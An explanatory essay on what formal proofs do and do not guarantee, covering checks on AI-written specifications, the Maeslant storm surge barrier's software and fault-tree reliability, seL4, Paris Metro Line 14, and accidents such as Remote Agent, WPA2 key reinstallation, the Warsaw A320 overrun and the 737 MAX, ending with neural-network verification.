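When a model writes the specification, researchers test whether it accepts faulty programs. The pipeline behind SWE-Proof requires the original, faulty program to fail verification, which shows that the specification at least excludes the reported fault. It also makes small changes to the correct program and checks that the verifier rejects most of the results. AI auditors then try to write a wrong program that passes, much as DafnyCert looks for a second program with different outputs. A simpler check rejects any proof containing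 "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating existing code into a formal model by fixed rules that someone can verify. An error in a rule then needs correcting only once, while a language model may make a new error in each translation. They also suggest running the formal model and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Neither method helps determine what the program should do.

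AI judges can examine that question, but in a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, they missed a quarter of the failures in specifications that language models wrote for Rust programs. Comparing a model's specification with a trusted one can also mislead, because the trusted one may be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a collection of programming tasks in Lean, and found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. A correct specification for one of those 80 tasks could therefore fail to match the reference.

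People can still read the specifications, but there are more and more of them. Ma and colleagues inspected some of their 500 specifications by hand and found those correct. They say it was not feasible to inspect them all, so they rely on the automatic checks and the AI auditors for the rest.

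## The service record of systems built with proofs

The AI-written proofs of 2026 are too new to have a service record, but engineers have used formal methods on a few safety-critical systems that have run for decades. The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, is especially informative because it has formally specified software and a legal limit on its probability of failure.

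### A storm surge barrier that closes itself

The barrier stands in the Nieuwe Waterweg, a shipping channel about 360 metres wide between Rotterdam and the North Sea. Its two gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, normally rest in docks on the banks. To close the barrier, the control system floods the docks to float the gates and opens the dock doors. A motorised unit called the locomobile then pushes each gate into the channel, where the gate takes in water and sinks onto a sill.

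The top layer of software, BOS, forecasts water levels. It orders a closure if it expects more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level in Rotterdam or 2.9 metres in Dordrecht, according to *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a review by Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, the Dutch government's advisers on computing projects. BOS sends commands to BesW, which runs the pumps, valves and dock doors. BesW commands BesL, which drives the locomobile. Staff can take over, but the barrier is designed to work without them. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) explains that the designers put a person's chance of failing at such a complex task at 1 in 1,000, which they thought would undermine a barrier meant to be as reliable as a dike.

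The design requirement for the whole barrier was at most one failure to close in 1,000 requests. BOS had stricter targets, which Chaudron and colleagues give as 1 in 10,000 for failing to close and 1 in 100,000 for failing to open. Failing to open is more dangerous because water from the Rhine could build up behind the gates and destroy them. CGI, which manages BOS, estimates that demonstrating the required reliability by testing would have taken at least 2,000 years.

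### What the developers proved in the 1990s

The safety standard that guided the project "highly recommended" formal methods for systems at its strictest level, which included BOS. The developers wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of C++. They used the Z notation to specify what each function should do and Promela to describe the order in which processes act and exchange messages. The model checker Spin can analyse models written in Promela.

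Spin exposed significant errors and omissions in early designs. The developers also used it to show that their models were free of deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever, and livelock, in which they stay busy without making progress. The tool for Z checked little more than syntax and types, so people had to search for missing cases by hand. Chaudron and colleagues report that the team found more errors by writing the formal specifications than by analysing them afterwards. They add, "Not a single line of program code was completely proved correct."

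The developers never formalised the BOS script, the module containing the rules for when and how to operate the barrier. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, describes later work with Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, to turn part of the script into formal requirements. According to the written rules, BOS sends a message to the harbour control centre and then raises the water in the docks. Goorden and colleagues first formalised this as a ban on raising the water until the harbour had confirmed the message. BOS experts pointed out that if no confirmation arrives in time, BOS is supposed to issue a warning and carry on. A controller proved to meet the first version could have left Rotterdam unprotected if a single confirmation had been lost.

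BOS is a carefully engineered system with some proofs about its design, so its service record can't show how well fully proved software performs. Most of the people who built it said in interviews that formal methods had made it better, but no second team built BOS without formal methods for comparison.

### Later checks of the control software

Researchers have since examined all three layers. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Madlener and colleagues of the BOS component that detects excessive water levels. They translated its C++ code into the language of PVS, a theorem prover, compared it with the Z specification and found some discrepancies. These show that the programmers did not follow the specification exactly when they wrote the code by hand. A discrepancy is not necessarily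 dangerous, because the code may be right and the specification wrong.

In *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software*, Visscher built a model of BesL from a description of more than 500 pages and extracted 17 properties from Rijkswaterstaat's documents. Some properties could not be checked because the model had too many states. Most of the others held, but four were false, which Beers and colleagues attribute to errors in the written description of the system.

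Beers and colleagues modelled BesW using a design document with 15,000 lines of low-level controller code. Their model has about 5 × 10^14 states. They checked 40 properties, of which 36 held immediately and three held after rewording. The remaining property described a function that the engineers had since abandoned. The work also revealed a fault in the design document that lets the controller switch on more pumps than the electricity supply allows when pumps malfunction.

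One of the reworded properties originally stated that certain gates in the dock door open whenever the dock level is below −2.4 metres. Counterexamples showed that whether they open also depends on the position of the ball joint, the hinge on which the barrier turns, and on whether the gates are already open. Rewording a false property until it holds is risky unless someone confirms that the new version is still what safety requires, so it helps that Beers and colleagues consulted experts on the barrier. The experts also tested the method by supplying one property they knew to be false, which the method caught.

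The model uses a limited set of water levels and leaves out some combinations of pump and valve failures. It also assumes that BOS sends its commands in a sensible order. The design document allows BesW to accept a command to move a gate out while the dock door is still shut, but the model excludes that command. Safety in this case depends on rules in BOS that its developers never formalised. Beers and colleagues also verified the design document, not the program running at the barrier.

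### How analysts calculate the chance of a failure to close

The official probability comes from a fault tree, a diagram that starts with "the barrier does not close" and branches down through the possible causes to events such as a broken valve or a software error. Analysts add the probabilities of unlikely events if any one of them is enough to cause a failure, and multiply the probabilities of two independent events if both have to happen.

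Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, illustrates this with a simplified tree of four systems: the gates, the power supply, the control system and the decision system. Each fails on 1 request in 100. Without backups, the barrier fails on about 4 requests in 100. Suppose every system except the gates has a backup that fails 1 time in 50. Each of those three then fails completely with probability 1/100 × 1/50, or 0.0002, and the total is:

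0.01 + 3 × 0.0002 = 0.0106

The barrier now fails about once in 100 requests, almost always because of the gates. The real tree has over 1,200 pages and an accompanying database of more than 7,000 lines.

The official figure has changed a great deal since the barrier opened:

| Year | Probability of failing to close, per request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 in 1,000 | Design requirement |
| 2003 | About 1 in 10 | New analysis by the consultancy NRG |
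| 2005 | 4 in 100 | Fault tree, before counting repairs by staff |
| 2006 | At most 1 in 100 | Rijkswaterstaat's analysis for the coming storm season |
| 2025 | About 1 in 100 | Figure used by Mooyaart |

Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the jump in 2003. The designers had estimated one failure probability for all the software tasks together, while NRG estimated one for each task, and NRG's lowest value for a single task was higher than the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a first-rate safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. The hundredfold change in the estimate therefore came largely from different assumptions about the software and the people running it, rather than from newly discovered faults in the code.

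By 2006 the estimate had fallen again. Bijl (2006), in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, a Rijkswaterstaat report, confirms that the barrier did not meet the requirement of 1 in 1,000. An external review had, however, judged 1 in 100 to be realistic and achievable. Bijl calculated that relaxing the requirement to 1 in 100 would raise the water levels that dikes between the sea and Rotterdam must withstand by up to about 20 centimetres. Rijkswaterstaat accepted the weaker requirement because only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike would need raising, and 1 in 100 is now the legal limit.

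To meet the limit, the agency introduced risk-based maintenance and formal procedures for staff to repair hardware or software failures during a closure. The designers had automated the barrier to avoid human error, but its official reliability now depends partly on staff intervening when the automation fails. Mooyaart reports that the managers have still struggled to stay within the limit.

Hardware failures, software failures and common-cause failures (several identical parts failing for the same reason) all contributed heavily to the total in the 2005 tree. Human error and external events such as fires each contributed less than 5 percent.

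### Events missing from the calculation

A fault tree covers only the events that someone has put in it. Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, listed 58 events that the official analysis might have missed and studied three in detail. One was a group of poorly understood events whose probabilities had to come from expert judgement. Another was ageing, because the tree assumes that parts fail at a constant rate however old they are. The third was the reliability of the operators' repairs, which nobody had verified. Waasdorp concludes that such events could raise the probability of a failure to close to ten times the official figure, or lower it by up to half.

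A tenfold increase would return the estimate to about 1 in 10, where it stood in 2003. Waasdorp warns that the combined figures are illustrative and should not guide decisions, because they rest on a few experts' averaged judgements and assume that different problems are independent. Others share the general concern. Rijkswaterstaat's own assessment in 2022 found that nobody could independently verify the analysis, and Waasdorp quotes another review that called it "full of mistakes".

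### How much a software proof could change the figure

If a fraction f of the probability comes from software failures that a proof could rule out, eliminating them all would multiply the total by 1 − f. This would bring the total from 1 in 100 back to the original 1 in 1,000 only if they accounted for 90 percent of it.

The share appears much smaller from the available figures. If BOS meets its target of 1 failure in 10,000 and the total failure probability is 1 in 100, making BOS perfect would reduce that total by at most 1 percent. In Mooyaart's simplified tree, making both the control system and the decision system perfect would reduce the total by about 4 percent, from 0.0106 to 0.0102.

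Software has more weight in the real tree. Waasdorp found that the tree's most important path to failure went through the software that operates the dock doors. Analysts had rated this software using an outdated method, and moving it up one reliability class reduced the tree's overall result by a fifth, from 0.70 to 0.56. These numbers are so high partly because the tree does not yet include repairs by operators. They are still hard to reconcile with the 4 in 100 from 2005, which also excluded repairs, so the relative change is more useful than the absolute numbers. Even the relative change may overstate the benefit, because operators might be able to recover from a dock-door fault.

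A proof would therefore plausibly reduce the official figure by between a few percent and a few tens of percent, but only if the analysts accepted it as grounds for a better software rating, since the tree has no place to enter a proof directly. The gates, pumps and power supply would fail as often as before, and the possible tenfold error from omitted events is much larger than any of these reductions.

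Operating experience suggests that the ratings for some of the software may be too pessimistic. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing examined about 2,100 incidents over 12 years at the Maeslant barrier and the neighbouring Hartel barrier, and traced none to faults in the software it reviewed, BesL and the Hartel barrier's control system. This finding does not cover BOS, and the reviewers could obtain only a small part of the log files.

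### seL4 and leaks through timing

The seL4 kernel is a small program that controls which other programs can use a computer's memory and processor. In 2009, its developers completed the main proof that about 8,700 lines of its C code do what an abstract specification requires, which rules out crashes and memory errors in that code. Later proofs extended this result to the machine code for certain processors and showed that, in a suitably configured system, one program cannot change or read another's data without permission.

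The original proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and some short passages of assembly code work correctly. Devices that can write directly to memory, such as network cards, must be trusted or blocked. The proof about reading data also leaves out anything a program could learn by measuring how long operations take.

That exclusion became much more important in January 2018, when researchers disclosed an attack called Spectre. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions come next and start running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it loaded may remain in a cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor read a memory location whose address depends on a secret, then time later memory accesses to work out which location was read.

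The model behind seL4's proofs includes neither speculative execution nor timing, so Spectre did not refute any theorem about seL4. But on an affected processor, the proof that one program cannot read another's data no longer guaranteed that the data was secret. The people who wrote the proof had stated the exclusion openly, but they could not have known how easily attackers would exploit it. The developers have since worked on "time protection", in which the kernel divides up caches or clears them when it switches between programs. On some processors, software cannot clear everything that might leak, so time protection also needs hardware changes.

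### Paris Metro Line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport used the B method to develop the line's safety-critical software, which among other things keeps trains a safe distance apart. In this method, engineers start with an abstract specification and add detail in stages until they have a program. Each stage produces proof obligations, statements that must be true for the new version to agree with the previous one. Automatic provers handled more than 90 percent of the project's roughly 27,800 proof obligations, and people guided the proofs of the rest. A tool then translated the final version into about 86,000 lines of Ada code.

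The proofs show that the detailed program agrees with the abstract specification and preserves the safety properties stated there. The developers were confident enough in the proofs to omit unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, but they still tested the complete system.

Engineers at ClearSy, a company that sells tools and services for the B method, reported in 2007 that nobody had found a fault in this software since the proofs were finished. The line was still running version 1.0 after nearly nine years. This record is impressive, but it comes from a company with an interest in the method and covers only the software developed with B, not breakdowns elsewhere on the line.

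For random hardware errors, such as a memory chip corrupting a number, the designers used a separate technique called the coded processor. In simplified form, the computer stores A × x in place of each number x, where A is a large constant. Adding two stored numbers gives another multiple of A:

A × x + A × y = A × (x + y)

If a hardware error replaces the result with a random number, the chance that it is still a multiple of A is about 1 in A. Further codes detect whether the processor has used the wrong variable or an out-of-date value. When a check fails, the system goes to a safe state, which for a train usually means stopping. Engineers can calculate the probability of an undetected hardware error from the size of the code, and they rely on the proof to exclude systematic faults in the program.

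### Reading a clean record

The Maeslant barrier closes for a test once a year and only rarely for a storm. *Software Engineering with Formal Methods* (Wijbrans, Buve and colleagues, 2008) dates its first autonomous operation to November 2007, about ten years after it opened. Even if about 30 closures had all succeeded, the formula for failure-free tests would support only a failure probability below about 1 in 10, with 95 percent confidence. Supporting 1 in 100 would take about 300 closures, or roughly three centuries at the present rate. Monthly equipment tests add evidence about individual parts but do not reproduce a closure in a storm.

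Line 14 has far more operating hours because its trains run all day. If 20 trains each ran for 6,000 hours a year, they would have run for about a million hours in the nine years before ClearSy's report. With no dangerous software failures in that time, the failure rate would probably be below about 3 per million hours. This is good evidence of reliability, but that upper limit is still nearly 3,000 times higher than one failure in a billion hours.

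It is also hard to tell how much of a good record is due to the proofs. The BOS team used independent testers, design reviews and strict coding rules, and Chaudron and colleagues thought these techniques strengthened one another. Line 14 used the coded processor and extensive whole-system testing. Organisations that pay for proofs tend to be careful in other ways, and people are more likely to write about successes than failures. Airliner software, most of it developed without such proofs, also has an excellent record.

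A long service record can be a reason to keep software rather than replace it. Rijkswaterstaat planned to replace the hardware and software of BesL and the Hartel control system. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing advised it to keep the existing software unless that proved insufficiently reliable, because 25 years of use had probably exposed most of the remaining faults and Rijkswaterstaat would have to build up the same trust in a new program. It also told the agency to collect every available fault report and log file from the suppliers, so that analysts could measure how often the software had failed.

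## Accidents and incidents in software that met its specification

After a failure, investigators can often work out which premise of a proof was false. A system that has never failed gives engineers little evidence of how a proof can mislead.

Only two of the four well-known failures described here involved formal analysis. Researchers had checked part of NASA's Remote Agent with a model checker before it deadlocked in space, and others had published a proof about the WPA2 Wi-Fi protocol before it was broken. The other two, the overrun of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, involved no formal proof, and the software did what its written requirements said. An accident in software that nobody had proved correct is not a failure of proof, though people often confuse the two.

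### A deadlock in space

Remote Agent was an experimental program that planned and ran a spacecraft's activities without instructions from the ground. NASA tested it on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. One of the program's three parts, the executive, carried out plans by running many tasks at once.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a NASA team analysed the core services of the Remote Agent's executive in April and May 1997, while the software was still in development. The team turned about 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. They then used Spin to check that a task always releases its locks before it ends, and that it always stops if a condition it depends on no longer holds aboard the spacecraft. Spin took at most 20 seconds to check each version of the model. The work exposed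 five faults. Four were concurrency faults, which appear only when tasks run in certain orders, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency. The programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

One of the faults was in a background task that watched for inconsistencies:

1. The task reads a counter to see whether anything has happened since it last looked.
2. The counter has not changed, so the task decides to sleep until the next event.
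3. An event occurs before the task has gone to sleep.
4. The task goes to sleep and misses the event.

The team recommended a critical section, which stops other tasks from running between the check and the sleep.

Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had met 70 percent of its objectives, but engineers noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. As in the 1997 fault, one task had checked a counter, missed an event and gone to sleep because its code lacked a critical section. The rest of the spacecraft was working normally. The engineers found the cause that afternoon, and that Friday they ran a six-hour test that met the remaining objectives.

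The model checker was never run on the code that failed. Programmers wrote that code after the 1997 analysis ended, and nobody extended the analysis to cover it because the researchers' job was to evaluate the technique, not to validate Remote Agent. The false premise was that the analysis covered the code that flew. The case only loosely fits the description "software that met its specification" because the new code contained an ordinary programming fault.

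Testing missed the fault too. McHale quotes Muscettola, a member of the team, as saying they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. By the formula for failure-free tests, that would support a failure probability below about 1 in 1,000 per run, with 95 percent confidence, but only if the tests followed the operational profile. Havelund and colleagues point out that testers have no control over the order in which tasks run, which is very sensitive to the environment.

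After the flight, the NASA group that had done the 1997 work obtained the source code and gave itself a weekend to find the fault. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled those lines, and by Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. The search was easier because the group knew that a fault existed and that it involved communication between two processes. Members also recognised the pattern from 1997.

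People still disagree about the lesson. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) list the episode among the successes of formal verification in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, which recommends the method for artificial organs. Garret (2016), who worked on the project, writes in *Formal Verification*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that the team had wanted a small verified core that would keep everything built on top of it free of deadlock. Garret had believed this would work, but now thinks the fault refuted the idea.

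Each view seems right to some methodologists, but the two concern different claims. Model checking found this kind of fault wherever people applied it. This did not protect new code, because a task could still call the core's "wait" operation at the wrong moment. A proof about a core protects the code above it only if the proof covers every way that code can use the core.

### A secret key used twice

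When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called the four-way handshake. Both sides already share a secret, such as the network password. Each contributes a random number, and both calculate the same fresh session key from the secret and the two numbers. They then encrypt every later message with this key and a nonce, a number that starts at 0, goes up by one each time and must never repeat under the same key.

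A simplified version of the encryption shows why repeats are dangerous. The key and nonce produce a stream of random-looking bits, K, and the sender combines it with the message M by the operation ⊕, which flips each bit of M wherever K has a 1. If two messages use the same key and nonce, anyone who intercepts both can calculate:

(M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

The stream cancels out. An attacker who knows or can guess one message can now read the other without learning the key.

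Researchers published proof sketches for the handshake in 2005. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that, before the attack, there was a proof that the session key stays secret and a separate proof that the encryption protocol is secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack in more than a decade.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found an attack that uses a feature meant for unreliable radio links. The laptop installs the session key when it receives the third message and confirms this with the fourth. If the confirmation gets lost, the access point resends the third message. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and resets the nonce to 0, so it encrypts new messages with nonces it has already used. An attacker positioned between the two devices can cause this by blocking the confirmation.

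The attack did not contradict the theorem about the handshake, because the session key stayed secret throughout. Nor did it contradict the theorem about the encryption, because proofs about this kind of encryption assume that nonces never repeat under one key. The handshake and the encryption had been proved separately, and nobody had proved that the handshake would keep the encryption's nonces from repeating.

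The model was incomplete as well. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 work, each of which would have hidden the attack on its own:

- It did not explicitly consider the properties of the encryption layer.
- It included only one of the protocol's counters, and relied on that counter always increasing, which is not true of all devices that follow the standard.
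- It treated the handshake as a straight sequence of messages, leaving out the transitions that let counters reset.

Stating the missing property would not have been enough, because "no nonce repeats" might well have had a valid proof in a model where the third message never arrives twice.

The first repairs rested on informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around them. Cremers and colleagues then built a model with repeated messages, a power-saving mode that some of the new attacks had used, and an attacker who can exploit any repeated nonce. Without repairs, the model reproduced the original attack, which is good evidence that it included the relevant behaviour. They proved that, with two repairs in place, the keys stay secret and both sides agree on who they are talking to. The main repair forbids a device from resetting the nonce of a key it is already using.

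This proof also has limits. Cremers and colleagues state that it leaves out side channels, such as timing, and mistakes in particular devices. One such mistake, called Kr00k, made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a device had disconnected. This did not contradict the proof, because the chips did not behave as expected under the standard.

### Nine seconds without brakes

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two people died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) mentions no formal proof of the braking software. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the braking systems followed their designed logic.

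An A320 slows down with ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings, with thrust reversers on the engines, and with wheel brakes. Using spoilers or reversers fully in flight could cause a crash, so the software first had to establish that the aircraft was on the ground:

| System | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear legs compressed, with at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots |
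| Thrust reversers | Both main legs compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both legs turning fast enough |

The commission gives the wheel-brake threshold as 72 knots in one passage and as a fraction of a calculated reference speed in another.

These conditions required the two legs together to carry only about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, which was about 58,900 kg. But earlier arrivals had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew had added about 20 knots to the approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed. A storm front crossing the airport also produced a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10.

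The pilot banked slightly right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still producing a lot of lift at that speed, and the software did not register the left leg as compressed until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The alternative condition for the spoilers was not met either, probably because the wheels were sliding on a layer of water and not spinning up. The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first touchdown, but they did not work, and the crew could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers. The spoilers and reversers began to operate once the software registered the left leg as compressed, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

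By a rough calculation, the aircraft might just have stopped on the runway without the delay. From the moment the left leg registered, it slowed from 154 to 72 knots over 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of about 1.9 metres per second squared. At that rate, it would have needed about 2,000 metres to stop from 170 knots, its speed at first touchdown, when 2,030 metres of runway were left. Braking might have been weaker at first, though, because tyres grip less well while the wings still carry much of the weight.

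The designers had treated compressed landing gear legs or spinning wheels as equivalent to being on the ground. That assumption about the world was false for a fast, slightly banked landing on a wet runway, so the software could satisfy its specification while the aircraft rolled along the runway without spoilers or reversers.

The commission named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, noting that they could still have abandoned the landing. It added that the aircraft's design and gaps in its operations manual had affected what the crew did, and asked the manufacturer to consider an emergency override. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, by the RVS research group at the University of Bielefeld, describes a later analysis that found fundamental causes in the body of the commission's report that were missing from its list of causes.

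### One sensor and an assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air appeared too high, MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, without any command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor to measure this angle.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the plane's sensors. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after one of its sensors began giving wrong values, killing 157 people (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*).

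One bad sensor could make MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. This design was accepted because Boeing classed an erroneous MCAS activation as "major" rather than catastrophic. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that engineers assess each possible malfunction by its severity. A catastrophic malfunction has to be rarer than one in a billion. For a major one, KNKT gives a limit of 1 in 10 million, while Rushby gives 1 in 100,000.

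That classification depended on how pilots would respond. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and did not examine what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated in error. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Under Boeing's assumptions, relying on one sensor seemed acceptable, and the investigators wrote in their list of contributing factors, reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, that it "met all certification requirements". The requirement was wrong because it allowed a single faulty sensor to create a danger that pilots could not be relied on to control.

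The same aircraft had nearly the same problem on its previous flight, and that crew recovered. KNKT reports that MCAS pushed the nose down three times before the first officer said that the control column was too heavy to hold. An extra pilot in the cockpit also warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain used two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. A few minutes later he switched it back on, the nose-down commands returned almost at once, and he cut it off again for the rest of the flight. He later reported some faulty instrument readings but did not mention using the switches, so the next crew took off with the same sensor.

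So the assumption about pilots held only some of the time. If the sensor fails in this way on a flight with probability s, and the crew then fails to recover with probability q, the chance of a crash from this cause is s × q. Treating the malfunction as merely major is reasonable only if q is very small, and q depends on training, warnings and workload. The manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS.

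One alert in the aircraft's software did fail to work as intended. It should have shown when the two angle sensors disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. Checking the finished aircraft against the alert's specification could have caught the mistake, with or without a proof.

### Properties that would have exposed the faults

A safety conclusion needs a specification that excludes every hazard and a model that represents all real behaviour, and the proof also has to cover the code that runs. In each of the four cases, someone could have stated a property whose proof would have failed, provided that the model was detailed enough:

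| Case | Property | What the model would have to include |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Tasks never wait for each other forever | The code written after the 1997 analysis |
| WPA2 | No device uses a nonce twice with the same key | Repeated handshake messages |
| Warsaw | Spoilers and reversers work whenever the aircraft is on the runway | Banked landings, remaining lift and sliding wheels |
| 737 MAX | No single sensor fault causes repeated nose-down commands | A sensor that gives wrong readings |

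Researchers later ran such checks on Remote Agent and WPA2 and found the faults. Both faults involved long sequences of events that people find hard to foresee but computers can search thoroughly.

In the Warsaw accident, the property in the table conflicts with the requirement that spoilers and reversers never deploy fully in flight. Because sensors are imperfect, engineers cannot guarantee both in all conditions. A failed proof could have revealed the conflict, but people would still have had to decide which error was worse and how much authority to give the pilots.

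A proof would probably have added least in the case of the 737 MAX. Its designers had deliberately made MCAS read one sensor and judged the risk acceptable, so they did not need a model checker to find this. They misjudged how pilots would react, which a proof about the software would have taken as an assumption. Simulator trials with ordinary crews, repeated activations and the other warnings sounding would have tested that assumption more directly.

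### Why accident reports give no failure rate

Investigators write reports about accidents and serious incidents, so their reports cover failures but not successes. To estimate how often the A320's landing logic failed, an analyst would need to know how many A320s had landed fast, slightly banked and on wet runways, including those that stopped safely. The Warsaw report does not give that number, and explaining the accident did not require it.

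KNKT describes three 737 MAX flights with a faulty angle sensor, two of which crashed. This count is a misleading guide to how often crews fail, because investigators looked at the flight that recovered only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If other crews had handled a similar fault without further consequences, their flights might never have appeared in an accident report.

Reports also can't show how many accidents a proof prevented. If the 1997 analysis had covered all of Remote Agent's code, the flight would probably have gone smoothly and received little attention.

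Lists of causes also do not measure how much each cause contributed. KNKT's definition of a contributing factor, as World of Aviation reproduces it, includes anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and KNKT lists the factors in chronological order. If three of nine factors involved software, it would not follow that software was one-third responsible. KNKT warns that its reports "may be misleading if used for any other purpose" than improving safety.

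### Do most failures come from requirements?

Many engineers believe that safety-critical software usually fails because its specification is wrong, not because the code fails to meet it. If so, proving that code meets its specification addresses the less common cause of failure. Rushby shares this view and cited five documents about aircraft accidents and incidents to support it. They are good examples, but five selected examples cannot show what proportion of failures come from wrong specifications.

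The airliner accident record that Daniels and Tudor cite is the best evidence that software can contribute to accidents by meeting unsafe requirements. The Warsaw and 737 MAX accidents fit this pattern.

But aviation software goes through unusually strict checking against its requirements, which changes the mix of faults that remain. Suppose a project starts with 900 coding faults and 100 requirements faults, and its checks remove 99 percent of the coding faults but only half of the requirements faults. Nine coding faults and 50 requirements faults remain, so requirements faults make up about 85 percent of the total, up from 10 percent at the start. A high share of requirements faults may therefore mean that verification is working well, and it does not show that a project could safely do less of it.

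Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three verified distributed systems. Only two were in specifications, and most were in unverified code. However, the systems were prototypes, and the faults did not cause accidents.

Whether requirements errors dominate also depends on how people classify failures. Warsaw could count as a requirements error, because the conditions for using the spoilers were too strict for that landing. It could equally count as a false assumption about runways and wheels, or as a crew error, which is how the commission classified it. Someone who counts every false assumption about the world as a requirements error is much more likely to find that requirements errors dominate than someone who keeps the two separate.

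The claim is plausible for aviation, but nobody seems to have tested it with a representative sample of failures. Researchers could collect failures before knowing their causes, including those that pilots or backup systems caught in time, and have several people classify each one independently.

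## Proofs and probability bounds for AI systems

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that a training process adjusts until the network does well on examples. Nobody writes a rule for each case, so nobody can check the rules one by one. But a trained network is still a mathematical function, and tools can prove statements about it of this form:

*For every input in the region X, the output lies in the set Y.*

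For a network that recognises road signs, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y might contain the outputs that mean "stop sign".

### A network with two neurons

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them can do the job of the three-line program that picks the higher of two temperature readings, a and b:

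y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b)

For positive readings, the second neuron outputs b. If a ≥ b, the first outputs a − b, and the total is a. Otherwise the first outputs 0, and the total is b.

Suppose both readings are between 300 and 310, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 315. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference a − b lies between −10 and 10, so the first neuron outputs between 0 and 10. The second outputs between 300 and 310, so y lies between 300 and 320. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property. The output could reach 320 only if b were 300 in the first neuron and 310 in the second at the same time.

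Halving both ranges gives four smaller regions, which the engineer can check separately:

| a | b | First neuron | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 305 | 300 to 305 | 0 to 5 | 310 |
| 300 to 305 | 305 to 310 | 0 | 310 |
| 305 to 310 | 300 to 305 | 0 to 10 | 315 |
| 305 to 310 | 305 to 310 | 0 to 5 | 315 |

None of the bounds exceeds 315, so the property holds. The engineer could also split the proof into two cases, with the first neuron on or off. If it is on, y equals a, and if it is off, y equals b, so y is at most 310 either way. These are the same two cases as in the proof of the three-line program. A network with n such neurons can have up to 2^n combinations of on and off, so practical tools calculate tighter bounds than plain intervals give and split into cases only where they have to.

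### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that splits on neurons in this way. They tried it on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and output advisories such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One property they checked was that, within certain distances and speeds, a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

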